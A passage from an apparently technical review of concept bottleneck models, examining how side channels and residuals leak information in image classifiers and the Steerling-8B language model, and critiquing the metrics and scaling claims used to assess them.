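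The accuracy figures suggest that the hybrid relies heavily on its side channel. Without corrections, the hybrid was about 26 points more accurate than the independent model. If cutting off the side channel would remove that whole advantage, doing so would change at least about 26% of the hybrid's answers.

A model can respond perfectly to corrections and depend even more on its side channel. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, where an independent side channel picks the class within each superclass, holding the side channel constant changes 80% of the answers. If such a model detects the right superclass in only 60% of images, correcting the superclass raises accuracy from 60% to 100%. When the model is given the true superclass, the leakage also meets both conditions for being benign. Debot and Marra make the general point that a model can use its concepts heavily, and so respond well to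 corrections, while much of the information about the answer is still in the side channel.

### Explanations that cover only part of the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without saying how to test the claim. On the usual measures, such as concept accuracy, response to corrections and the ranking of weights, the hybrid model does about as well as the independent model or better.

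Debot and Marra define interpretability in a way that researchers can test. They call a prediction "representation interpretable" if it comes only from units with a known meaning, and "functionally interpretable" if a person can understand how the model combines its units. A linear model that copies its answer from one unlabelled unit is functionally interpretable, because a person can see from the weights exactly what it does, but it is not representation interpretable. The hybrid model is probably less representation interpretable than the independent model, which has no side channel, even if both models rank their concepts in the same order.

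Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also gives only a partial explanation when its concept list is incomplete. The leaky model at least gives the right answer, explains part of it and can be corrected, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

This reply confuses explaining which animal it is with explaining the model's output. For "no stripes, no fur", a model without leakage gives snakes and frogs a probability of 50% each. The concepts fully account for this output even though they do not determine the animal, and the user can tell from the even split that information is missing. A leaky model may give "snake" a probability of 95% from the same visible concepts. It is more useful to someone who only needs the answer, but a user who wants to check the answer cannot see where the confidence came from.

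Parisini and colleagues put more weight on being able to check a model, especially in medicine. If even a flexible predictor is not accurate enough when given the true concept values, and nobody can add more concepts, they advise developers to conclude that the dataset does not suit a concept-based model. They mention side channels as a possible solution, as long as the model does not rely on them too much.

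Developers who use a separate side channel can show users the usual answer beside the one from Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode, which predicts from the concept scores alone. If the usual answer is "snake" and the bottleneck answer is "frog", the user learns that the concepts alone do not support "snake". This comparison does not reveal leakage inside the concept scores, because bottleneck mode leaves that leakage in place.

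## What the side channel reveals about missing concepts

If a model answers "snake" with its side channel and "frog" without it, the vocabulary may lack a concept that separates the two animals. This is true if the only concepts are "stripes" and "fur", and adding "scales" would solve the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly reasons that automatically generated concept lists lack information present in the images, because models that use these lists are less accurate.

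A side channel can raise accuracy even when no concept is missing from the list. The label predictor may be too simple to combine the concepts, or the model may detect the listed concepts badly. The data may contain a misleading cue that the side channel picks up. The side channel may also be easier to learn to use than the concepts.

### Concepts that the label predictor cannot combine

Suppose a collection contains tigers (stripes and fur), bears (fur only), striped fish (stripes only) and frogs (neither). The model must answer "yes" when an animal has exactly one of the two properties, a task known as exclusive-or. The two concepts determine the answer completely. A linear label predictor computes

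w₁ × stripes + w₂ × fur + b

and answers "yes" when the result is positive. To get the fish and the bears right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive too. To get the frogs and the tigers right, neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b may be positive. Their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which now can't be positive. No weights meet both demands, so the predictor gets at most three of the four animals right.

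The two extra units that Debot and Marra use in their version of this example would solve the problem. A single unit *z* that is 1 only for tigers would also solve it, because stripes + fur − 2*z* − 0.5 is positive for bears and fish and negative for tigers and frogs. A developer who inspected this unit would find that it responds to tigers and might add "big cat" to the vocabulary. The new concept would work only because it gives the predictor the combination of stripes and fur that the predictor could not compute. A more flexible label predictor would work without any new concept.

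The digit-addition task is a larger version of the same problem. The concepts identify the digit in each of two images, and the answer is their sum. Debot and Marra give each possible sum its own yes-or-no output. The output for 7 should be "yes" for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but "no" for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. In a linear layer, the scores for the first two pairs always have the same total as the scores for the last two, because both totals include a 3 and a 4 in each position. A linear layer therefore cannot get all four pairs right, just as it could not for stripes and fur.

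Models with such limited label predictors were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or very inaccurate and independent of it. The output format is partly responsible. If *a* and *b* are the two digits and the model picks the sum *k* with the highest score, the linear score *k*(*a* + *b*) − *k*²/2 is always highest for the correct sum.

The concept memory reasoner, which applies learned logical rules, should have been able to add the digits from the concepts alone, but it also needed its side channel. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees they had trained on the true concept values, it became almost perfectly accurate with almost no reliance on the side channel. The concepts and the rule format were therefore good enough, but ordinary training had failed to find the rules.

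### Concepts that are listed but badly detected

A side channel can also make up for a concept that is on the list but that the model has trouble detecting. In their robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule that decides each robot's type, so they know which concepts matter. With all seven of those concepts on the list, a plain bottleneck classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, against 88% for an unconstrained network. A missing concept can't explain this gap, because the list was complete. The model detected one of the seven concepts, whether the robot has knees, no better than chance. When the researchers corrected the model's predictions for all seven, accuracy rose to 92%.

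They also tested the incomplete list described earlier, which has no general concept for pointy or flat feet and cannot describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was only about two points below that of the unconstrained network. A missing concept can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on some examples while hardly affecting the average.

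Bad labels cause a similar confusion. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a bird classifier with no side channel, using the concept values annotators had marked for each photograph. It identified 37% of the birds correctly from the annotators' values and 47% from its own predictions, perhaps because the concept predictor averaged out some of the annotators' mistakes. With an ordinary side channel, accuracy was 76%, and it fell only to 74% when the concept values came from another bird.

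Majority-vote labels for the 112 concepts identify every bird species, although these figures, taken at face value, suggest that the concepts reveal little about species.

### Shortcuts and convenience

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with what the answer means. If every snake in the collection lies on sand and every frog sits by a pond, the background separates them as well as scales would. The side channel then adds real information about these photographs. We can't tell from accuracy on similar photographs whether that information comes from the animal or the background, but we could tell by testing the model on photographs with swapped backgrounds.

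Methods that choose concepts automatically can turn a shortcut into a named concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a trained teacher network and adds concepts that reduce the disagreement between the teacher and a small bottleneck model. It stops when the concepts explain the rest of the teacher's behaviour, and names them automatically. The paper warns that the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so the bottleneck reproduces any shortcut the teacher uses.

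A model sometimes uses its side channel unnecessarily, as the digit-addition models with neural label predictors did until training penalised this use.

In a bird classifier with the complete concept list, adding an ordinary side channel raised accuracy by only four points, to 79%. But when Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the side-channel values with those from another photograph, accuracy fell to 4%, so nearly every correct answer depended on the side channel.

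### A procedure for telling the causes apart

Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the true concept values and treating a large gap to 100% accuracy as a sign that the list is incomplete. This can blame the vocabulary for a weak classifier or for photographs that are simply ambiguous. A few more comparisons, all on examples held out from training, separate most of the causes:

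1. Fit two predictors to the true concept values, one of the type that the model uses and one more flexible, such as a neural network. If only the flexible one is accurate, the model's label predictor is too simple.
2. Compare the flexible predictor with an unconstrained network that receives the original input. If the network is clearly more accurate, the input contains something useful that the concepts lack, which may be a shortcut.
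3. Replace the true concept values with predicted ones. A large drop in accuracy points to poor detection.
4. Add candidate concepts, retrain the model, and check whether it relies less on its side channel, for instance through a higher Sidechannel Independence Score, without becoming less accurate.

If the first three comparisons find no problem and the model still depends on its side channel, convenience is the likely explanation.

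The clothing classifier and the robots provide figures for most of these comparisons. For the robots, the column for true values gives the bottleneck's accuracy after every concept is corrected.

| Task and concept list | True concept values | Unconstrained network | Predicted concepts, no side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0% | 92.7% | 57.1% |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
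| Robots, all 7 concepts in the rule | 92.0% | 88% | 84.5% |
| Robots, 12 concepts without general foot shape | 85.7% | 88% | 77.6% |

The first row is the clearest case of a missing concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tried a three-layer network on the true values of the eight clothing concepts and found no significant improvement over the linear classifier, so a weak label predictor was not the cause. Detection errors accounted for a loss of only about three points.

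The second row shows the results of adding three concepts for the season in which people wear each item. The side channel raised accuracy by 35 points with the original eight concepts, but by less than 0.1 points with all eleven. With the added concepts, the model also needed less side-channel dropout during training to keep its concepts more important than its side channel.

This shows that the eight concepts did not distinguish every kind of clothing, but it is weaker evidence that season was the missing concept. The season labels follow from the kind of clothing, so they partly restate the answer. Splitting the tops and the shoes into arbitrary types A, B and C would also have allowed 100% accuracy from the true values. A fair version of step 4 would include such an arbitrary grouping as a control and test whether the model can recognise the new concept on items it did not see in training.

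Step 2 can fail when the concept labels contain information that the photographs lack. In the earlier example with 22 bird concepts, the classifier given the true concept values beat the unconstrained network even though the list was incomplete. Giving the second network both the photograph and the true concept values makes the comparison better, because any advantage over the flexible predictor then comes from the photograph.

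Step 4 can mislead, because a developer can always reduce reliance on the side channel by removing it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this for a language model whose internal state is the sum of concept terms and a residual. Without the residual, the concepts account for the whole state by construction, which gives a perfect score. But the model predicted text worse throughout training than it did with the residual, so the paper does not treat the score as a sign of better concepts.

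### What the contents of a side channel can show

These comparisons can show that something is missing, but identifying it requires a closer look at the side channel. In CREAM, the model behind the clothing results, each side-channel unit connects to only one kind of clothing. Variation between images was largest in the units for clothing that the eight concepts can't separate from other tops or shoes, including T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots.

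The pattern shows which classes need the side channel, but not which property separates them. Kalampalikis and colleagues found no clear structure in the correlations between the side channel and the concepts. A constant unit also doesn't prove that the concepts identify its class. The model can predict "pullover" by default when the T-shirt and shirt units are both low, so the pullover unit never has to change.

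An unused side channel is also weak evidence that a list of concepts is complete. In their model that predicts whether celebrities are smiling, the only side-channel unit was constant, although the true values of the seven concepts predicted smiling with just 84.5% accuracy. Perhaps the photographs offered nothing more that the network could use, since an unconstrained network reached only 78.5%. But the unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and training can leave it stuck there. Many of the model's other internal variables were also constant, which the researchers call "dead".

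Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances that their October 2026 model learns between concepts and unlabelled variables. The plots covered two animal photographs, with nine concepts such as "stripes", "flippers" and "paws" and 20 unlabelled variables. Different variables were linked to different concepts, and the links changed between the two photographs. The researchers suggest that comparing many photographs could help show what each variable encodes, but leave this to future work.

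These covariances describe shared uncertainty within a single photograph, so, as Marcou and colleagues acknowledge, an unlabelled variable can vary with a concept across the dataset and still have almost no covariance with it. Their training also penalises dependencies between variables, which may hide weaker links. A variable that encodes a separate missing concept might have no link to any listed one. The covariances are therefore better for predicting where a correction will spread than for identifying which concepts are missing from the vocabulary.

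A more direct method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a suspected concept from the model's internal values. Skirzyński and colleagues did this with concept embeddings on the incomplete robot list. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted from the embeddings whether the feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The embeddings contained the missing concept in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not reliably extract, and the model made little use of it. Finding a concept in a side channel therefore doesn't show that the concept influences the model's answers.

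### Turning learned vectors into named concepts

An earlier method tries to turn the side channel into named concepts. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP to score a list of named concepts, then add a few unnamed vectors and train them to reduce the remaining error. These vectors form a side channel, but each has the same format as a word embedding, so it can move towards the embedding of an actual word.

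The second stage replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. Each replacement starts near the average of the existing concepts, and training minimises

error in the answer + α × (1 − average similarity to the closest candidate words),

along with a penalty on complicated classifiers. The candidates are nouns and adjectives from a large collection of image descriptions, and the researchers found that averaging over the five closest worked well. The process continues until no unnamed vectors remain.

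In one example, the original concepts could not separate honeybees from dragonflies or hawthorns from peaches. The method found "nectar" for the first pair and "rough" for the second, and the model then classified the example images correctly. The next table compares accuracy before and after the search with the accuracy of a linear classifier on the full embedding.

| Images | Original concepts | With discovered concepts | Full embedding |
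|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

The discovered concepts closed between two thirds and three quarters of the gap for animals, fruit, hairstyles and vehicles, but only about a third for electronics and a fifth for birds.

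Higher accuracy does not prove that the names are right. Each new vector gives the linear label predictor another direction of the embedding. Training chooses that direction because it helps with the task, and it would probably help under any name. The penalty also pulls each vector towards several words at once, so the result may be a blend that no single word describes well. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph of a bee, so the "nectar" score may mostly reflect the flower underneath. If so, the method has found a shortcut and given it a plausible name. Scoring a photograph of a bee on a window would be a good test of this.

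Shang and colleagues also added unnamed vectors to Label-Free CBM on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stopped improving at around 15 vectors. A linear classifier with ten classes depends on at most nine directions of the embedding, because only the differences between class scores matter. About nine well-chosen vectors would therefore be enough in principle, whatever concepts were on the original list, so the plateau doesn't show that the vocabulary lacked about 15 concepts.

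### Unlisted concepts and information without a short name

The small gain on birds has two possible explanations. One is that the missing concepts have names that nobody listed. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words don't capture the subtle differences between species well, and they recommend a more specialised list of candidates. Birdwatchers, for example, call the stripe above a bird's eye a "supercilium", which a list of everyday terms probably lacks. The other is that two species may differ by a slight combination of proportions and shades that even experts have no short term for. In both cases, the side channel would carry information that the current vocabulary can't express.

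An experiment with people could help to separate these cases. One group would look at photographs for which a side-channel unit is high or low and describe the difference in a few words. A second group, with no access to the unit's values, would use only that description to label new photographs. If N is the second group's labels, Z the side channel and C the listed concepts, then

I(Y;N|C) / I(Y;Z|C)

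compares what the description adds about the answer with what the side channel adds. For the unit that separates snakes from frogs, the description "has scales" would supply the full half bit, a ratio of 1. Using human labels also avoids rejecting a good name just because CLIP can't detect the property.

A high ratio means that some short description works, but several may work equally well. In photographs of snakes and frogs, "has scales", "has no legs" and "lies on sand" could all give a ratio of 1. To distinguish between them, the researchers would need photographs of animals with some of these properties but not others, such as lizards, which have scales and legs, or snakes in water. If the unit responds to lizards as it does to snakes, "has scales" becomes more likely and "has no legs" less likely.

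A low ratio is harder to interpret. The first group may have missed the right description, or the unit may mix several named concepts. Suppose "scales" and "webbed feet" are both missing, and one unit holds their sum while another holds their difference. A linear label predictor can recover both concepts, but neither unit matches either name on its own. Researchers should therefore test candidate names against all the units together. Mahinpei and colleagues found that their spare unit sometimes held information about concepts that were already named, so such mixing does happen in practice.

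Researchers can also test whether people learn the distinction from examples alone. If people learn to sort new photographs reliably but no short description lets others do the same, the information is visible to people but hard to name. If they can't learn to sort them even after many examples, the unit may depend on patterns that people do not notice. Because "short" is a matter of degree, researchers could measure how the ratio rises as they allow longer descriptions.

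A method's failure to find a name means little unless the method can find names that are known to exist. Researchers can check this using datasets with shortened concept lists. Marcou and colleagues removed 76 of the 85 animal concepts, so researchers could apply a naming method to the side channel and count how many of the removed concepts it recovers. The robots allow an even cleaner test, because their designers know which concept is missing and how much it matters. If a method regularly recovered these missing concepts, its failure to name another unit would be some evidence that the unit's content has no short name.

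## Known concepts, learned concepts and a residual in an 8-billion-parameter language model

Most of the models described so far are image classifiers with at most about a thousand named concepts. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs, which built the model, introduced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and later published the details in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model also has two side channels: 101,196 concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual.

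### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model fills in its most confident predictions first. For each position, its layers compute a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token and its context. An ordinary language model multiplies *h* by a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's output score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable.

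Steerling-8B inserts a concept module before this last step:

1. One small network gives each named concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1, and another gives each learned concept a score uⱼ.
2. Every concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module multiplies each vector by its score and adds up the results, so the named concepts contribute k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and the learned ones û = Σ uⱼUⱼ. In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring named concepts and the 128 highest-scoring learned ones count.
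3. The module subtracts both sums from the hidden state to get the residual, ε = *h* − k̂ − û.
4. The output layer receives the total, k̂ + û + ε.

The output layer is linear, so the score of any token *y* splits exactly into three terms:

score of *y* = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for *y*. The first two terms split further into one term per concept. If "Mediterranean cuisine" has a score of 0.5 and its vector multiplied by the weights for "olive" gives 4, the concept adds 2 to the output score of "olive".

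Suppose the model has to complete "The cat sat on the", and the two leading candidates have these scores:

| Token | Named concepts | Learned concepts | Residual | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| "rug" | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

The split is exact regardless of what the concept vectors mean. It shows how much each vector added to a score, but not whether the vector's name describes what it encodes.

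### Training losses and the use of true labels

The training corpus has more than a trillion tokens, too many to label by hand, so the company automated the labelling. A language model generated about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages, or chunks. The company then clustered and merged the tags into a library of concepts, mostly topics. A smaller model used this library to label the whole corpus, with roughly eight concepts per chunk.

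The "true" labels are therefore another model's predictions. When a language model graded how well these labels fitted unseen chunks, they averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a small study with people, annotators who saw only the words most typical of a concept recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases. The library's names did better than the labels, with annotators rating them 3.98 out of 5 on average for 34 of these word lists, against 3.50 for names that other annotators had written.

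Pretraining minimises the sum of four errors, all with the same weight:

- The language error is high when the model gives the missing tokens low probabilities.
- The concept error compares the named concepts' scores with the labels.
- The reconstruction error is the squared distance between û and *h* − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that the labels mark as present.
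- The independence error penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the learned concepts do not repeat the named ones.

The third error trains the learned concepts to carry everything in the hidden state that the true labels leave out, so Steerling-8B's main side channel is there by design.

Each concept label applies to a whole chunk rather than to particular tokens, so the concept error combines the scores of the chunk's blanked-out tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

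The finished model's concept error of 0.002 is weak evidence that its concept scores follow the labels. With eight labels out of 33,732, a predictor that gave every concept the same low probability in every chunk would have an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reported an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which is better evidence.

The company also tried to limit leakage. Its example is a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. Attribution would still show correctly how much the score affected the output, but the name "sports" would describe it incompletely. To discourage this, training replaces k̂ with k̂_true before the output layer, every time at first and half the time later in pretraining. When it does this, the language error can't add extra information to the named scores, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues. The replacement stops during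 mid-training, a shorter second phase with 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model.

In a test on a smaller model, phasing out the true labels during pretraining did not affect how well the model predicted text, but it made the concept vectors match their names less well. The company measures this match by listing the tokens that each vector promotes most and asking a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they fit the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 when training kept using true labels half the time, and about 2.6 when it phased them out.

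Neither that rating nor the company's other three metrics measure leakage, because none of them compares the information in the named scores with the information in the true labels, as CTL does. Steerling-8B has eight times as many named concepts as its hidden state has numbers, and with that many vectors to choose from, graded scores could encode a great deal besides topics. The limit of 32 named concepts per token restricts this but does not prevent it.

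### What concept contribution counts

To measure how far predictions depend on the concept module, the company defines concept contribution as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over many predictions. For "mat" in the example, it is (2 + 7) / (2 + 7 + 1) = 0.9. For Steerling-8B after mid-training it is 0.876, so the residual accounts for the other 0.124.

The numerator includes the learned concepts, which have no labels in training. In the example, the named concepts account for only 0.2 of the 0.9 and the learned concepts for 0.7. For Steerling-8B, the company's papers and posts discuss only the combined figure of 0.876. Almost any division between the two groups could produce that figure, so it is not evidence that named concepts drive most predictions. One of the company's experiments, described below, suggests that the learned concepts' share is at least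 substantial, because a change that affected only their vectors lowered the total by about a tenth.

Guide Labs interpreted an earlier figure of over 84% as a sign that the model does not do its real work in a side channel, but that conclusion applies only to the residual. If side channels include everything outside the named concepts, the figure doesn't usefully limit how much of the work could happen there.

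Even as a measure of the residual's influence, concept contribution has two weaknesses. First, a token's probability depends on how its score compares with the scores of other tokens. In the example, the concepts add 9 to both "mat" and "rug", so the choice between them depends entirely on the residual, although concept contribution is 0.9. Second, the formula uses absolute values, so terms that cancel still count in full. If the named concepts add 6 to a score, the learned ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts together add only as much as the residual, but concept contribution is 11/12, or 0.92.

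A better measure would leave out one part at a time and record how often the model's top choice changes, as Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score does for classifiers. Leaving out the learned concepts and the residual together would show how much the model can do with its named concepts alone.

### Smaller models without the residual or the full table

The company tested its design choices on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Training it without the residual lowered its HellaSwag score from about 0.36 to 0.31. HellaSwag questions have four options, so random guessing scores 0.25, and the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The company kept the residual, partly because nobody knew how this drop would grow with model size.

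The residual was apparently added late. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a module that passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. They reported that models with and without the module learned at almost the same rate, and called interpretability a "fixed tax". This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment, in which a model without the residual did clearly worse.

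One possible explanation is that Steerling-8B compresses the vectors for its learned concepts. Uncompressed, they would form a table with 101,196 rows and over 400 million numbers. The company builds every row from the same 256 basic vectors, which makes the table about 15 times smaller. In a second experiment, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compression left accuracy unchanged but lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

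Compression has this effect because it makes every learned concept a weighted sum of the same 256 vectors. However many learned concepts are active, û can vary along at most 256 directions, while the hidden state has 2,304 dimensions in the smaller model and 4,096 in Steerling-8B. Anything in the remaining directions has to go through the named concepts or the residual.

The model without a residual also had a compressed table, so it lost both an unlabelled path and most of the directions its learned concepts could otherwise have used. The December 2025 description does not mention compression. If those earlier models had full tables, their learned concepts could have carried nearly everything the residual carries now, which would explain why they did so well without one. Training a model with a full table and no residual would test this.

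A third experiment raised the number of learned concepts from three times the number of named ones to five times. The increase made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising if the extra concepts are combinations of the same 256 vectors.

Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This test differs from the experiment in which a model had to learn without a residual. The developers had switched the 8-billion-parameter model's residual off at random during training, 10% of the time and later 30%, much like side-channel dropout in classifiers, so the output layer had already learned to work without it. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the model's software package, calls the residual a "small correction term", which fits the test on the finished model better than the other experiment.

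### The late rise in overlap

The named and learned concepts are supposed to hold different information, so that suppressing a named concept does not leave a learned copy in place. The company uses the independence error from training to measure overlap between them. This error is zero when no number in k̂ has a linear relationship with any number in û.

During pretraining, the overlap stayed low for about two thirds of the run and then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The company attributes the rise to two changes in the training schedule. By then, the model had to predict text with most of the tokens masked, and it received true labels less often. Mid-training used a milder schedule and an additional penalty, which brought the overlap down. Instruction fine-tuning then raised it to its highest reported value.

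| Stage | Concept contribution | Overlap | Fit between vectors and names (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.851 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| After mid-training | 0.876 | 1.55 | 3.77 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.893 | 2.86 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution also rose during pretraining, from 0.62 to 0.85, much of it while overlap was rising. Larger concept vectors may partly explain why both rose. Doubling every number in û quadruples the overlap without making û any more closely related to k̂, and larger concept vectors also tend to raise concept contribution. A higher contribution does not mean a cleaner division between the two groups, since the model has both its highest contribution and its most overlap after instruction tuning.

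The company reports that overlap decreases as models grow. It also reports that Steerling-8B had even less overlap than forecast from its smaller models, but this is doubtful because it is true of only one of the company's two forecasts. The forecast based on total computation alone was 2.16, well above the actual 1.55. The forecast that treats model size and amount of data separately was 0.62, less than half the actual value. This second method fit the smaller models much better, explaining 94% of the variation between them, compared with 75% for the first.

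### The claim of a small fixed cost

The company's main claim is that the concept module imposes a small, fixed cost that does not grow with scale. To test it, the developers trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the module. One kind predicts the next token, and the other fills in blanks as Steerling-8B does. For each computing budget *C*, they found the model size with the lowest loss and fitted the curve

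lowest loss = a × C^α,

where α is negative because loss falls as computation grows. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope α. They also fitted a second curve that levels off at a limiting loss, which no amount of computation can reduce. The table gives both results with 90% intervals.

| Model | Slope α | Limiting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
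| Next token, with concept module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Fill in blanks | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Fill in blanks, with concept module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the fitted slope is steeper with the module than without it for both kinds of model, and the intervals do not overlap. The company's summary of the paper instead describes the models with the module as following the ordinary ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap". If the fits are taken literally, the ratio of the loss with the module to the ordinary loss falls by about 2% for next-token models, and about 4% for the others, each time computation grows tenfold, so the models with the module would become better with enough computation.

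The company does not believe this either. It argues that the concept library is the same size in every model and so affects the small ones most. The concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. On this account, small models with the module do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. This is plausible, but it also means that we can't use these fits to estimate how much the module worsens a large model's performance. The limiting losses don't resolve this, because their intervals are wide and overlap within each pair.

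The computing budgets in the fits run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, although the company describes its results as covering three orders of magnitude. Models with and without the module have budgets in common only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used far more, 7.6 × 10²², but there is no comparable model without the module. The experiments therefore show no sign of a growing penalty from the module over a tenfold range of computation, and they do not measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

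Two other results bear on the claim only indirectly. The curve with a limiting loss, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This difference means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than forecast. The prediction is fairly good across such a large gap in scale, and much better than the straight line's 2.25. It shows that the loss is predictable, but not that the module has little effect on performance. Steerling-8B also averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models had different training data and used at least twice as much computation, so the comparison cannot isolate the module's effect.

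### What the measured cost leaves out

There is a more basic problem with treating this as the cost of interpretability. The residual is whatever remains after the module subtracts the two concept sums from the hidden state. Adding all three together therefore gives back the original:

k̂ + û + (*h* − k̂ − û) = *h*.

As long as the module keeps the residual, the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without a concept module, as the paper notes in an appendix. This is true no matter how short the concept list is or how badly the model detects the concepts.

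If the model wrongly gives "cooking" a score of 1 in a passage about tax law, the sum k̂ includes the vector for "cooking" and the residual automatically includes its negative. The two cancel, so the model predicts the same tokens as it would without the error. In normal use, the concept scores describe the hidden state without restricting it. They affect the output only if someone edits a concept while holding the residual fixed, or removes the residual.

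The module can still affect performance through training. Reducing the concept error changes what the layers learn, randomly removing the residual makes the model rely more on its concepts, and the module uses parameters and computation. The scaling study measures the combined effect of all three, which is the performance lost by arranging the hidden state so that concepts describe much of it. It does not measure how much performance would be lost if the model could use only its named concepts, because the model can still use everything outside them.

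Replacing k̂ with the true labels does not close the gap, because training sometimes also replaces û with its target, *h* − k̂_true. The two replacements again add up to *h*, whatever the labels are.

Removing the residual, as in the HellaSwag experiment, comes closer to measuring how much performance is lost by making the model legible, but the model still has three learned, unlabelled concepts for every named one. A full test would also remove the learned concepts, and the model would almost certainly perform poorly. The labels apply to whole chunks, which average about 112 tokens, so a model given only the true labels would have to make the same prediction at every position in a chunk. The labels might indicate that the text is about Mediterranean cuisine, but not that the previous word was "olive".

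Steerling-8B's named scores vary from token to token, so they could support better predictions than chunk labels do. Some of the variation is legitimate, because a concept may apply to one phrase in a chunk and not to another. The rest could be leakage. Chunk labels cannot separate the two, but the company also built a smaller dataset of about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens, which it used to train the model to respond when a user amplifies a concept. Researchers could use held-out text labeled in the same way to check how much information the named scores contain beyond the labels.

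### Names for the learned concepts

If people could name the learned concepts, much of the side channel would become part of the vocabulary of named concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple way to find names. The method is to multiply a concept's vector by the output weights, list the tokens the vector promotes most, and look for a common theme.

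The company found one concept for British spellings and another for the word "you" in six languages. Others distinguish spelled-out numbers from digits, respond to typing errors, or represent broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file. These learned concepts concern the form of the text, whereas the original library consists mostly of topics. A model needs information about form to predict individual tokens, and much of it can apparently be named in a few words, though the labelling process missed it.

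The company scored every concept in several ways to compare the named concepts with the learned ones. One score, computed from the model's vectors, combines three measures of how focused and distinct a concept is. Named concepts mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45 and learned ones 0.20 to 0.30. A language model also rated the concepts from 0 to 10 after seeing their top tokens and assigned labels. Both groups scored around 7 or 8 for crispness and mostly between 5 and 7 for usefulness.

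These ratings show that many learned concepts promote tokens that seem to belong together, but not that the names are right. The promoted tokens show how a concept affects the output, not when it becomes active. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favourite" might respond to British authors, to a spelling earlier in the passage, or to something else that tends to precede such words. The rater also saw the proposed name together with the tokens, and people can easily find a theme in a list after reading its title. A stricter test would ask people to use the name to predict where the concept is active in new text.

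The company also plotted all the vectors in two dimensions. Named and learned concepts occupy separate regions, which the company takes as confirmation that the two groups differ in structure. But every learned vector is a combination of the same 256 basic vectors, a restriction the named vectors don't have, so the groups might separate on a plot even if their meanings were similar. For the same reason, the 101,196 learned concepts cannot all be independent of one another, and many may be variations of the same concept.

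The overlap figures suggest that some learned concepts repeat ones already in the library, so even a correct name for a learned concept would not prove that the library lacked it. The concepts for spelling and broken Unicode are stronger evidence of a gap, because a library of topics is unlikely to cover them.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

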